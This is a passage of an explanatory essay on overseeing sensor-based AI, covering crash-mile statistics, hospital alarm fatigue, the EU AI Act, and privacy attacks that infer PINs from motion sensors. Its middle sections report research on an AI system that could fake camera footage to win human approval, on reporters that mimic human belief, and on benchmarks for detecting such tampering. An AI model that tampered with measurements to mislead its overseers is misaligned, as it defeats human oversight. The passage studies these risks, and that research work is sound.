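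Medicine can use randomised trials. In the EAGLE trial, described by Shaulian and colleagues, some primary-care clinicians received an AI model's reading of their patients' ECGs. These clinicians diagnosed more cases of weak heart pumping within 90 days than those who did not receive the readings. The trial showed that the model was useful without anyone explaining how it worked, although it remains uncertain whether patients were healthier in the long run.

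Outcome testing also avoids some problems with inspection. Experts often disagree about what a signal means, and a heatmap can look convincing when it is wrong. A death or a missed hurricane track is much harder to dispute. For common failures that are easy to recognise, results are probably better evidence of safety than anything an auditor could learn from the signals.

### How many miles are enough

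Rare failures are harder to measure. Suppose each mile carries the same small probability p of a fatal crash, whatever happened on earlier miles. The chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest plausible value of p after n miles without a death, statisticians look for the value that would make such a good record only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

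When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is p ≈ 3/n. To show that a car causes fewer than one death per 100 million miles, roughly the rate of road deaths in the United States, a company would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death. Any deaths along the way increase the distance required.

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show fewer than one death per 100 million miles |
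|---|---|
| 0 | 300 million |
| 1 | 474 million |
| 2 | 630 million |

A fleet of 950 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would take almost nine years to cover 300 million miles. Waymo has driven more than 200 million. Even if nobody had died in any crash during those miles, the upper bound on the death rate would be 1.5 per 100 million miles. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a difference in injury rates can be clear over the same distance. Fewer injuries probably mean fewer deaths, but a car could be very good at avoiding ordinary collisions and still handle a rare, deadly situation badly.

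Cruise had a good record before October 2023. Quinn Emanuel repeats the company's statement that the crash caused its first pedestrian injury in over five million miles. By the same formula, even five million miles without a pedestrian injury would be compatible with a rate of up to 60 per 100 million miles. The statement is also questionable, because NHTSA opened its investigation of Cruise after two reports of crashes involving pedestrians. Yet Cruise's leaders cited the overall safety record when they decided to keep the cars on the road the day after the crash.

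California's minimum test distances are far too short to establish safety on their own. Under the draft rules, a company must test for at least 50,000 miles before it can apply to deploy ordinary driverless cars. If a car drove that far without a particular type of failure, the upper bound on the rate of that failure would still be one every 16,700 miles. This is a good reason for the California DMV to require a safety case as well.

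The formula also applies to audits of data. An auditor who checks 300 randomly chosen labels and finds no mistakes can say that at most about 1% are wrong. This holds only if the auditor would have recognised every wrong label, which is often impossible with signals.

### Changed conditions and unknown causes

The calculation assumes that the risk stays the same. If a company has driven 300 million miles in dry cities and then expands to snowy ones, the old record is weaker evidence about the new risk. A software update raises the same problem. Most of the program may be unchanged, so the old miles are still relevant, but there is no formula for how much weight to give them. The ECG model whose score fell from 96.5% to 84.8% on outside data shows how much results can change in a new setting.

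Simulation can add miles quickly and include snow, glare or falling pedestrians. It helps only to the extent that simulated sensors and people behave like real ones, and someone has to think of each situation first. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise employees had dismissed the possibility of tracking a pedestrian through this kind of crash with phrases such as "insane hypothetical".

Crash statistics also don't identify causes. They would count the San Francisco crash as one serious injury and leave out the blocked lidar, the mistaken detection of a side impact and the wrong lane edge. Each of those faults needs a different repair. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars because, according to NHTSA, the collision detection software could make a car pull over when it should have stayed still.

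Cruise could not have waited for ordinary driving to show that the repair worked, because a similar crash might not happen for many millions of miles. Engineers would have to recreate the situation on a test track or in a simulator, and to do that they would first need to learn from the logs that the software had mistaken a person under the front of the car for someone at its side.

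## Human oversight when people depend on the sensors

Auditors can study a crash for months, but a person who supervises a system while it runs may have only a few seconds and a screen of readings. Hospitals have long experience with this kind of supervision. In one children's unit, nurses did not respond to two thirds of the alarms, often because no action was necessary. Supervisors also usually rely on the same sensors as the system, so if those sensors are wrong, the screen may still look normal.

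### Noticing, understanding and intervening

A supervisor must notice that something is wrong, understand it well enough to choose a response, and intervene before anyone is harmed. Each of these steps is difficult when the data is a stream of many sensor channels.

Nobody can watch every channel, so supervisors rely on software to raise an alarm. More channels mean more false alarms. Suppose a patient monitor has ten channels, and each raises a false alarm in 1% of minutes, independently of the others. One channel would produce about 14 false alarms a day. With all ten, the chance of at least one false alarm in any minute is 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%, so a nurse would hear false alarms in about 138 of the day's 1,440 minutes. If the monitor sounded only when at least two channels raised an alarm in the same minute, this would fall to about six minutes a day, but the monitor would miss any problem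 that affects only one channel. Real channels are also not independent, since a patient who rolls over can disturb several sensors at once.

When an alarm signals low oxygen, the nurse has to work out whether the patient is in danger or the sensor has slipped off a finger. The nurse can check both at the bedside, but a supervisor who has only the data would find it much harder to tell. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, argues that having a human in the loop "is not always a meaningful mitigation". She says that when a model relies on thousands of data points, a person could not realistically sift through them to determine whether its output was wrong. For example, a minute of readings from one smartwatch, the Pixel Watch 2, contains 19,500 numbers.

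Khlaaf is describing AI systems in general, and her argument is weaker when a supervisor can tell that an answer is wrong without finding what caused the error. A nurse who sees a patient sitting up and chatting doesn't need to examine the trace to reject an alarm for a stopped heart. The argument is much stronger for a warning about a disease that has no symptoms yet, because the doctor has nothing to compare the warning with without another test.

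People are also too slow to correct many controllers. A robot that updates its joint targets 50 times a second makes 100 updates in the two seconds a driver might need to react to an unexpected hazard. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, point out that engineers control fast systems, such as fuel-injector pumps, by setting limits in advance and having software enforce them. This works only if engineers can describe every situation in which the limits matter.

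Manheim and Homewood also warn that a person whose job is to approve a decision the computer has already made may add only a "veneer" of oversight. They argue that real oversight requires understanding the system's inputs, outputs and parts, and how it responds to change. But depending on an instrument is not a weakness in itself, since, as they note, a speedometer gives drivers a more accurate idea of their speed than their own senses do.

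### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has similar requirements. Under the current text of Article 14, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively while they are in use.

| Ability | What Article 14 says supervisors must be able to do | Difficulty with sensor data |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Monitor the system and detect anomalies and unexpected performance | Supervisors depend on alarms, many of them false |
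| Understand | Know the system's limits, interpret its output correctly and remain aware that people tend to over-rely on it | One reading can have several causes, and explanations can mislead |
| Intervene | Override the output, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | The harm may happen too fast, or stopping may be dangerous |

A robot that is lifting someone out of a bath, for example, cannot simply switch off.

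Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require anyone to read raw signals. Companies must enable supervisors to oversee the system "as appropriate and proportionate", taking into account the interpretation tools available. A hospital might rely on heatmaps, although heatmaps of ECG models are often unreliable. The article also sets no test of whether oversight works, such as the share of simulated faults that a supervisor has to catch. But when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

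These requirements do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as safety components in the electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

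Article 14 will not apply directly to many sensor-driven machines. Cars are covered by separate EU vehicle law. The 2026 regulation moved machinery, which would probably include a care robot, to the part of Annex I that also leaves the details to sectoral laws. The Commission must now write the AI Act's high-risk requirements into machinery law, according to the online guide *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*. The law firm Osborne Clarke describes a Commission proposal to move medical devices to the same part of Annex I. The wider medical-device reform is not yet law, although the European Parliament's health committee has adopted its position on it (Pharmazeutische Zeitung, *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*).

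### Hospital alarms

Bedside monitors provide some of the best evidence on how people respond to sensor alerts. In adult intensive care, devices raise about 820 alarms per patient per day, or one every 105 seconds, and more than 80% need no clinical intervention, according to *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*.

The share of alarms that matter can be even lower on children's wards. Healio's *Nurse response rate to monitor alarms low in hospital pediatric units* (2019) describes a study in which nurses did not respond to 67% of alarms. The researchers cite rates of up to 152 alarms per patient per day outside intensive care, with as few as 1% clinically important. PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017) reports that nurses filmed at a children's hospital took more than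 ten minutes on average to respond.

Ignoring an alarm is often reasonable, so these figures do not measure how often nurses make mistakes. At 152 alarms per patient per day, a nurse who spent one minute on each alarm would need more than ten hours a day for four patients, almost all of it spent on alarms that did not matter.

Nurses may also ignore the rare alarm that matters. In psychology experiments, people quickly learn to ignore alarms or respond more slowly when many are false, according to *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*. Researchers call this alarm fatigue. In interviews for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*, one nurse described a colleague who had her back to a patient when the patient's blood pressure suddenly dropped. Someone had silenced the alarm, so nobody noticed in time. Staff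 resuscitated the patient, who did not recover well.

Many alarms also end before anyone can check them. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* found that 87% of 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit lasted 30 seconds or less. A nurse who arrived a minute later might find a normal reading and have no way to tell whether the baby's oxygen level had dropped or the baby had kicked the sensor.

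### Warnings before a patient looks ill

Hospitals also use software that looks for early signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* surveyed 80 trainee doctors, and 42 of them found both the sepsis alert and an accompanying advice tool unhelpful. The most common complaint was that the tools often flagged patients who clearly did not have sepsis.

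Clinicians interviewed for *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system* often dismissed alerts that conflicted with their own assessment. They wanted to review the patient's information before deciding, but had to leave the alert window to do so. Their caution is sensible when the alert is wrong, but an early warning is most useful before a patient looks ill, which is also when a clinician who trusts visible signs is most likely to reject it.

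Sepsis warnings can still help. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a review, describes a randomised trial in Thailand in which 68.4% of patients received antibiotics within an hour when doctors had a machine-learning alert, compared with 60.1% without one. In another randomised project, a warning flag combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the typical wait for antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, though the pharmacists may account for some of the improvement. The evidence is fairly thin, as only three of the 11 studies in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* measured what happened to patients after hospitals introduced the alerts. But it suggests that people can benefit from warnings they find annoying and cannot fully verify.

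### A remote worker and a school bus

Supervisors make mistakes with readable data too. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

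The car had been right to stop, and human help made its behaviour worse, although nobody crashed and five other vehicles also passed the bus. The preliminary report does not explain the worker's answer. The worker had to rely on what the car transmitted, while someone at the roadside could have checked by looking at the bus.

### The diamond in the vault

A remote worker would be even less likely to catch a problem if the images themselves were false. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explores an extreme version of this in a thought experiment. ARC studies how to make AI systems do what people intend.

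An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. It relies on a model that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the diamond looks safe in the predicted footage, and the system searches for actions that lead to footage they would approve. Many of its plans are too complicated for people to follow, so they can judge the plans only by the predicted footage.

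The search might find a plan that leaves the pedestal empty while the camera shows a perfect picture of a diamond. To predict that picture correctly, the model has to account for the camera no longer showing the real room. Christiano and colleagues therefore describe the model as "knowing" this, meaning that its calculations contain the information. They call this information latent knowledge, and the problem is how to train the model to report it.

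### What the model represents and what a person would believe

The obvious approach is to add a second output, called a reporter, that uses the model's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People would train the reporter on simple cases where they were sure of the answer, and hope that it also answered correctly in complicated ones.

Two different kinds of reporter could pass this training. A direct translator converts the model's internal representation of the vault into an answer. For example, if the model represents what is at every point in the room, the translator checks the points above the pedestal. A human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage and gives that as its answer.

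| What happened | What a person would believe | Direct translator's answer | Human simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is in place and the camera works | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A thief visibly takes the diamond | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| The diamond is gone but the footage looks normal | Safe | Stolen | Safe |

The two reporters give different answers only when the footage is misleading, and people cannot label those cases correctly because the footage misleads them. Training rewards answers that match the labels, so it does not favor the direct translator.

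Human mistakes make the problem worse. Suppose people label 1,000 cases and get 20 wrong because the footage was misleading. The direct translator would disagree with 20 of the labels, but a perfect human simulator would match them all, so training would favour the simulator. A model that learns from experts' readings of EEGs has a milder version of this problem. ECG researchers can often avoid it by taking labels from an ultrasound scan, but nobody in the thought experiment has an equivalent way to see inside the vault.

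Christiano and colleagues look for any plausible case in which a method fails, because they want methods that work even in the worst case. They do not claim that training would usually produce a human simulator. Their thought experiment is therefore a good reason not to assume that a reporter is honest, but it can't be used to estimate how often a reporter would be wrong.

### Adding independent sensors

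Engineers often add extra sensors to protect against faulty ones. If each of three sensors has a 1% chance of giving a false reading, and their faults are unrelated, all three will be wrong together one time in a million. But suppose there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance of an event that makes all three give false readings. The chance that they are all wrong is then about 1 in 1,000, and adding a fourth sensor that the same event would affect hardly reduces it.

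A system that searches for plans people will approve could cause this kind of shared failure. If people compare three sensors, they will reject plans that make only one of them wrong, so any misleading plan that survives the search will make all three wrong. Christiano and colleagues support using many independent sensors but do not want to rely on them. They argue that the precaution may fail against sufficiently sophisticated systems, and they think it would be dangerous if people had to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

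Another proposal is to give people readings from extra sensors that developers don't train the model to predict. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* argues that a model might be able to infer that these sensors exist. A human simulator could then predict their readings too, and answer as a person would after seeing every reading. People could also run a new experiment afterwards, such as an X-ray of the vault, but this would fail if the instruments recording the result were unreliable too. ARC claims only that these failures are possible.

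Extra sensors work much better for most systems in use today. The heart-rate model in a watch cannot affect a chest strap, so the strap is an independent check. ARC's worry applies mainly to systems that can act on the world around their sensors and choose actions based on the readings they expect those actions to produce. A model that only classifies ECGs does not fit that description, though a robot controller or a system that runs a power station could one day fit it.

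### Detecting falsified measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned the vault problem into a practical test. It introduced four datasets in which several measurements are meant to show whether something is true, such as whether an object is still in a simulated vault. In the simple cases, the measurements always match the truth. In some harder cases, every measurement looks good although the outcome is bad, and the training data does not label these cases.

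The researchers gave each detection method pairs of cases, one a real success and the other a falsified one, and counted how often it ranked the real one higher. They also trained a model on the true answers, which a real supervisor would not have, to see how well a detector could do.

On three of the four datasets, some of the new methods beat simple ones. One of the better methods used cases where the measurements disagreed to learn which signs to look for inside the model. But on two of those three datasets, even the best method fell well short of the model trained on the true answers. On the fourth dataset, where the task was to judge whether computer programs were correct, simple methods did better than the new ones.

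Roger and colleagues created the falsified cases themselves instead of waiting for an AI system to produce them, and the models they tested had at most about seven billion parameters. The results therefore show that detection is possible in some artificial settings, but provide little evidence of how well it would work on a much larger model that had learned to mislead its supervisors.

### Sensors compared with text

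All four datasets consisted of text, so the basic problem also arises without sensors. Someone supervising a coding model may see only that a program passes its tests, and a model's chain of thought can omit the real reason for an action. In both cases, training can reward a model for what convinces people instead of what is true.

Sensor data adds some difficulties to human oversight. A supervisor can read a program and run it again, but can't go back and measure last night's blood pressure. Supervisors also depend on more software to display or describe the raw stream, and that software can be wrong. Sensors also give false readings without any interference, for example when an electrode comes loose or dirt covers a lens.

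However, physical measurements have an advantage over text because they have to be consistent with one another. Readings from a car's wheels, cameras and lidar should all agree on whether it is moving. In the Cruise crash, a mismatch in wheel speeds finally made the software stop the taxi. A false written report may contain no such mismatch, since the writer can make all the sentences agree.

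## Public discussion of sensor-based AI

Few people will supervise or audit an AI system, but anyone can complain about one, vote on how to regulate it or refuse to use it. To do this well, they need some evidence of what the system did. People can read a chatbot's bad reply, but they usually learn about a sensor-driven failure from a video or somebody else's summary. People also tend to worry less about motion sensors than about cameras and microphones, although software can work out a PIN from how a phone moves while its owner types.

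### A pizza recipe and a fatal crash

In May 2024, an AI-written answer in Google's search results suggested adding glue to pizza sauce so that the cheese would stick. A screenshot spread quickly. Anyone could see that the advice was bad, and readers soon traced it to an old joke on Reddit. Later that month, Google's head of search, Liz Reid, published an explanation and a list of changes, including less use of humour and forum posts. She also said that many other screenshots were fake, so people who could judge the text could not always tell whether Google had produced it.

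In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Three days later, the police released video from the car that showed the safety driver looking down and Herzberg seeming to emerge from darkness just before the impact. The local police chief had already suggested that even a human driver would have struggled to avoid her.

According to Hart, the car's data showed investigators that it had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her. The software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, but never as a pedestrian, and did not predict her path. It had no specific provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Nobody could have learned this from the video, and the full official account came out 20 months after the crash.

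The public debate began before then. Eight days after the crash, Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests in the state and called the video disturbing. The video showed that something had gone badly wrong, but it also made darkness seem like a better excuse than it was.

| What the public receives | What a lay person can judge | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot's reply | Whether the advice is wrong or offensive | Whether the screenshot is real, and why the model wrote it |
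| A video of a crash | Who was hurt and roughly how | What the software detected and decided |
| A company's summary | Whether the explanation sounds reasonable | Events the company left out, as Cruise did with the dragging |
| A chart of sensor readings | Whether a line rises or falls | Whether the scale is fair and the change matters |

Two cases can only illustrate this difference, and others would suggest the opposite. Anyone can see a driverless car blocking a junction, while a chatbot's political bias may show up only across thousands of replies. Some sensor failures also leave a written record. After a Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin, the public could read the question the car had sent and the remote worker's mistaken answer, "No".

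### How risky people think motion sensors are

In *Stealing PINs via Mobile Sensors*, Mehrnezhad, Toreini and colleagues (2016) asked 60 people how worried they were that each of 25 phone sensors could reveal their PIN. Participants imagined entering a banking PIN while a game with access to every sensor ran in the background. They were generally more worried about the camera and microphone than about motion sensors such as the accelerometer and gyroscope. Yet most could not think of a realistic way for a camera or microphone to reveal a PIN. One participant suggested that the camera might see the PIN reflected in her glasses.

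People were more concerned about the sensors they knew better, with a rank correlation of about 0.6. One participant had never thought about motion sensors, saying there was "nothing on the news about their risk". Half of the participants rated the sensors again after reading what each one measures, but their ratings of motion sensors changed little.

*Information Leakage through Mobile Motion Sensors* (Crager, Maiti and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 484 Americans and showed them an 83-second video about four attacks that use motion data: tracking someone's location, working out what they type, eavesdropping on their speech and recognising their device. Participants were generally unaware of the last three. More knew about location tracking, though they may have been thinking of GPS. All participants said they were concerned about such attacks, and 86.4% would be upset or very upset if an app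 collected private information without permission.

The two studies may have had different results because one told people what a sensor measures and the other told them what an attacker could learn from it. Someone can understand that an accelerometer measures acceleration without guessing that it could reveal a PIN. But Crager and colleagues did not measure concern before the video, and a video about attacks would probably worry most people for a while. They also did not ask about cameras, so the direct comparison with cameras comes from the smaller study, which its authors call a pilot.

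In interviews, people have differed on whether health wearables raise privacy concerns. None of the 15 people with serious mental illness in *Assessing the Use of Wearable Mobile-Monitoring Devices* had privacy concerns, and one called the data "just basic stuff". In *Using Passive Sensing to Predict Psychosis Relapse*, 43 of 58 people with psychosis acknowledged possible concerns, and one compared the monitoring to wearing a wire. Most participants in *Acceptability of wearable technology for the early detection of dementia-causing diseases* thought that criminals would want their financial data but not their health data.

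### What software can infer from movement

Tapping a digit tilts and shakes a phone slightly, and the movement depends on where the digit is on the screen. Mehrnezhad and colleagues wrote web page code that recorded these movements as ten people typed PINs, and trained a model to identify the PINs from the recordings. With 50 possible PINs, the model's first guess was right 74% of the time, compared with 2% for random guessing. The same ten people provided the training and test data, so a stranger's PIN might be harder to identify.

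The model could also guess PINs one digit at a time. Its three best guesses for a digit included the right one 92.06% of the time. Three guesses for each of four digits give 3⁴ = 81 candidate PINs. If errors on different digits are independent, the chance that one of the 81 is correct is 0.9206⁴ ≈ 72%, compared with 0.81% for 81 random guesses.

Mehrnezhad and colleagues compared their attack with earlier ones. The table shows how often each attack found the PIN within a given number of tries, after training on the victim's own typing. A dash means they give no figure.

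| Sensors used | First try | Second try | Fifth try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion and orientation (Mehrnezhad and colleagues) | 79% | 93% | 99% |
| Accelerometer and orientation | 40% | 75% | 100% |
| Accelerometer | 18% | – | 43% |
| Light sensor | – | 50% | 65% |
| Camera and microphone | – | 30% | 50% |
| Microphone and gyroscope | 94% | – | – |

These experiments had different designs, so the comparison is rough. It suggests that people underestimated motion sensors, but their fear of microphones may still have been reasonable, since the attack with the best first-try result used a microphone.

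Motion can also reveal who someone is. *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users* (2023) describes a small 1977 experiment in which people recognised their friends 38% of the time from only the movement of eight objects attached to the body. The 2023 study used only head and hand movements to tell more than 50,000 virtual reality users apart. In *Inferring Private Personal Attributes of Virtual Reality Users* (2023), 1,006 people answered questions about their background, habits and health and shared recordings of themselves playing a rhythm game. Simple models consistently inferred more than 40 personal attributes from the movements.

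Earphones with motion sensors can pick up their wearer's speech from vibrations, without using a microphone. *A Survey of Earable Technology* (2025) describes an attack that worked well even when the sensors were limited to 200 readings a second.

People may still be right that cameras are riskier overall. *Sensor2Text* (2024), which presents a system for answering questions about a person's activities, describes wearable sensors as "much more privacy-preserving" than video. With only the motion sensors in a phone and watch, the system could recognise basic activities but was worse at details. It would be much harder to tell from wrist movement which bottle of pills someone had picked up, while a camera might show the label, the room and anyone else there.

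### Attitudes to brain data

Some headphones and headbands now record EEG signals outside hospitals. *U.S. public perceptions of the sensitivity of brain data* (Huang, Paul and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2017 survey in which 1,450 Americans rated 33 kinds of information from 1 (not at all sensitive) to 4 (very sensitive).

| Information | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Social security number | 3.86 |
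| Thoughts in your mind | 3.44 |
| Location over time | 3.35 |
| Graph of your brainwaves | 3.17 |
| Ability to focus during the day | 2.95 |
| Sleep patterns | 2.70 |
| Media preferences | 2.34 |

People rated brainwaves as less sensitive than the thoughts software might one day infer from them. This may be because they did not connect the two, or because they doubted that software could ever read thoughts.

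*The reluctant allure of neurotechnologies across cultures* reports four experiments with 627 people in Britain, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants considered technologies that infer emotions from brain activity, heart rate or pupil size. They were consistently less willing to share brain data than heart data, although they often judged heart data to be at least as reliable. In the United States, this reluctance was linked to seeing the brain as central to a person's identity. People therefore seem to judge the data partly by the organ it comes from. An ECG can reveal a person's age, sex and some diseases, even though a heart trace may seem less personal than brain data.

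People respond to what sensor data can reveal about them when researchers spell it out. In *The Impact of Device Type, Data Practices, and Use Case Scenarios* (2025), a study of eye tracking in the United States and Germany, participants were less comfortable with data that could reveal their identity or sexual preference than with data that could reveal alertness or stress.

Caution about brain data may be sensible even if people's reasons for it are partly symbolic. *BrainPhone* (2026) presents an attack that infers speech and identity from the signals of consumer EEG headsets, which already share raw data with other companies' apps. But the participants spoke or heard only the digits 0 to 9, so the attack is far from reading thoughts.

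### Informed consent

Consent is informed if people understand what they are agreeing to. Apps often do not need to ask permission to use motion sensors. When they do ask for data, the request usually names the data but not what someone could infer from it. Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* that Android's permission screens do not explain why an app wants access. Apple requires developers to give a reason, but neither Apple nor Google can check what happens to the data on a developer's servers.

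Radway and colleagues built an app that showed people what a language model could infer from their phone's contacts, calendar, current location and at most ten photos. Among the 465 people who tried it, seeing the inferences significantly changed what they said they would share in future, though the study did not track what they later did. The app used no motion-sensor data, and people can read their own calendars and photos. Being able to read data is therefore not enough for informed consent, because people may still not foresee what software will infer from it.

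What can be inferred from data can also change after someone has agreed to share it. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Neglect to Resignation*, interviewed 31 smartphone users in China up to four times between 2014 and 2023. At first, participants saw permissions as something an app needed to do its job. Once they noticed targeted adverts and AI inferences, they came to believe that those early permissions had helped companies profile them. By then, many felt they could do little about it. A person who shares wrist movements today cannot know what a model will be able to infer from them in ten years.

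Asking users more often would help only up to a point. About half of the participants in Crager and colleagues' survey wanted a warning every time there was a risk, but 42% said excessive warnings would be annoying. One participant in Mehrnezhad and colleagues' study did not "even review the permission list", because refusing would mean they could not use the app.

Meng and colleagues propose a record of which data supports each inference, along with software that applies a user's privacy rules automatically. People would learn more from this record than from the name of a sensor, but they would have to trust that the record was complete. Another option is to restrict what companies may do with the data, to protect people even from uses they did not foresee.

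### A citizens' jury

People can discuss such restrictions without being able to read the signals. Nesta's *A citizens’ jury exploring public views on neurotechnology and neurodata* describes three online sessions that the research foundation ran in March 2026 for the UK's data protection regulator. Twenty members of the British public watched short videos, questioned specialists and debated how to regulate brain data.

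Most jurors knew little about the technology at first, and several were surprised that their brain data had any value. But they soon drew careful distinctions between uses. Many accepted devices that warn tired drivers, but opposed using the same kind of data to monitor office workers' productivity. They feared that employers would discriminate against older or neurodiverse people, and that workers would find it hard to refuse. Most opposed a complete ban. They wanted simple opt-in controls, but when they voted on how to build trust, they favoured measures by regulators over those by companies.

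Twenty people cannot represent the country, and these jurors had expert help that most voters do not get. Still, the jury is good evidence that ordinary people can debate the uses of sensor data once someone has explained what it can reveal. They depend on that explanation being accurate, because few of them could read an EEG to check it.

### Visible harm and public attention

Driverless cars and medical devices are the strongest evidence that the public can debate AI systems even when people cannot read their data. Both have drawn detailed rules, including California's safety case requirements and the EU's AI Act. Legislators did not need to read a point cloud or an ECG to see that a car can kill someone or that a wrong diagnosis can harm a patient.

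It is therefore not obvious that sensor-based systems receive less attention than language models, and simple counts could mislead. Car companies must report certain crashes, so a count of official incident reports might make cars look more dangerous than chatbots. A count of social media posts might make chatbots look more dangerous, because strange replies are easy to share. Counts of safety papers depend on what researchers call their work. For example, a trial of an ECG model may appear in a medical journal without the term "AI safety".

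Attention can also grow quickly. *SoK* (2026), a review of motion privacy in virtual and augmented reality, describes research on the subject as relatively limited in August 2022 but much larger and more diverse since.

Some sensor failures attract less public attention because they leave nothing to see. Someone with high blood pressure whose Apple Watch never alerts them has no screenshot to post, and if they have a stroke years later, they may not connect it with the watch.

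Language models can also cause hidden harm, such as by ranking job applicants unfairly. But a journalist with access to such a model could test it in an afternoon by submitting pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. Testing the watch would require 30 days of readings from many people, plus a separate blood pressure measurement for each person.
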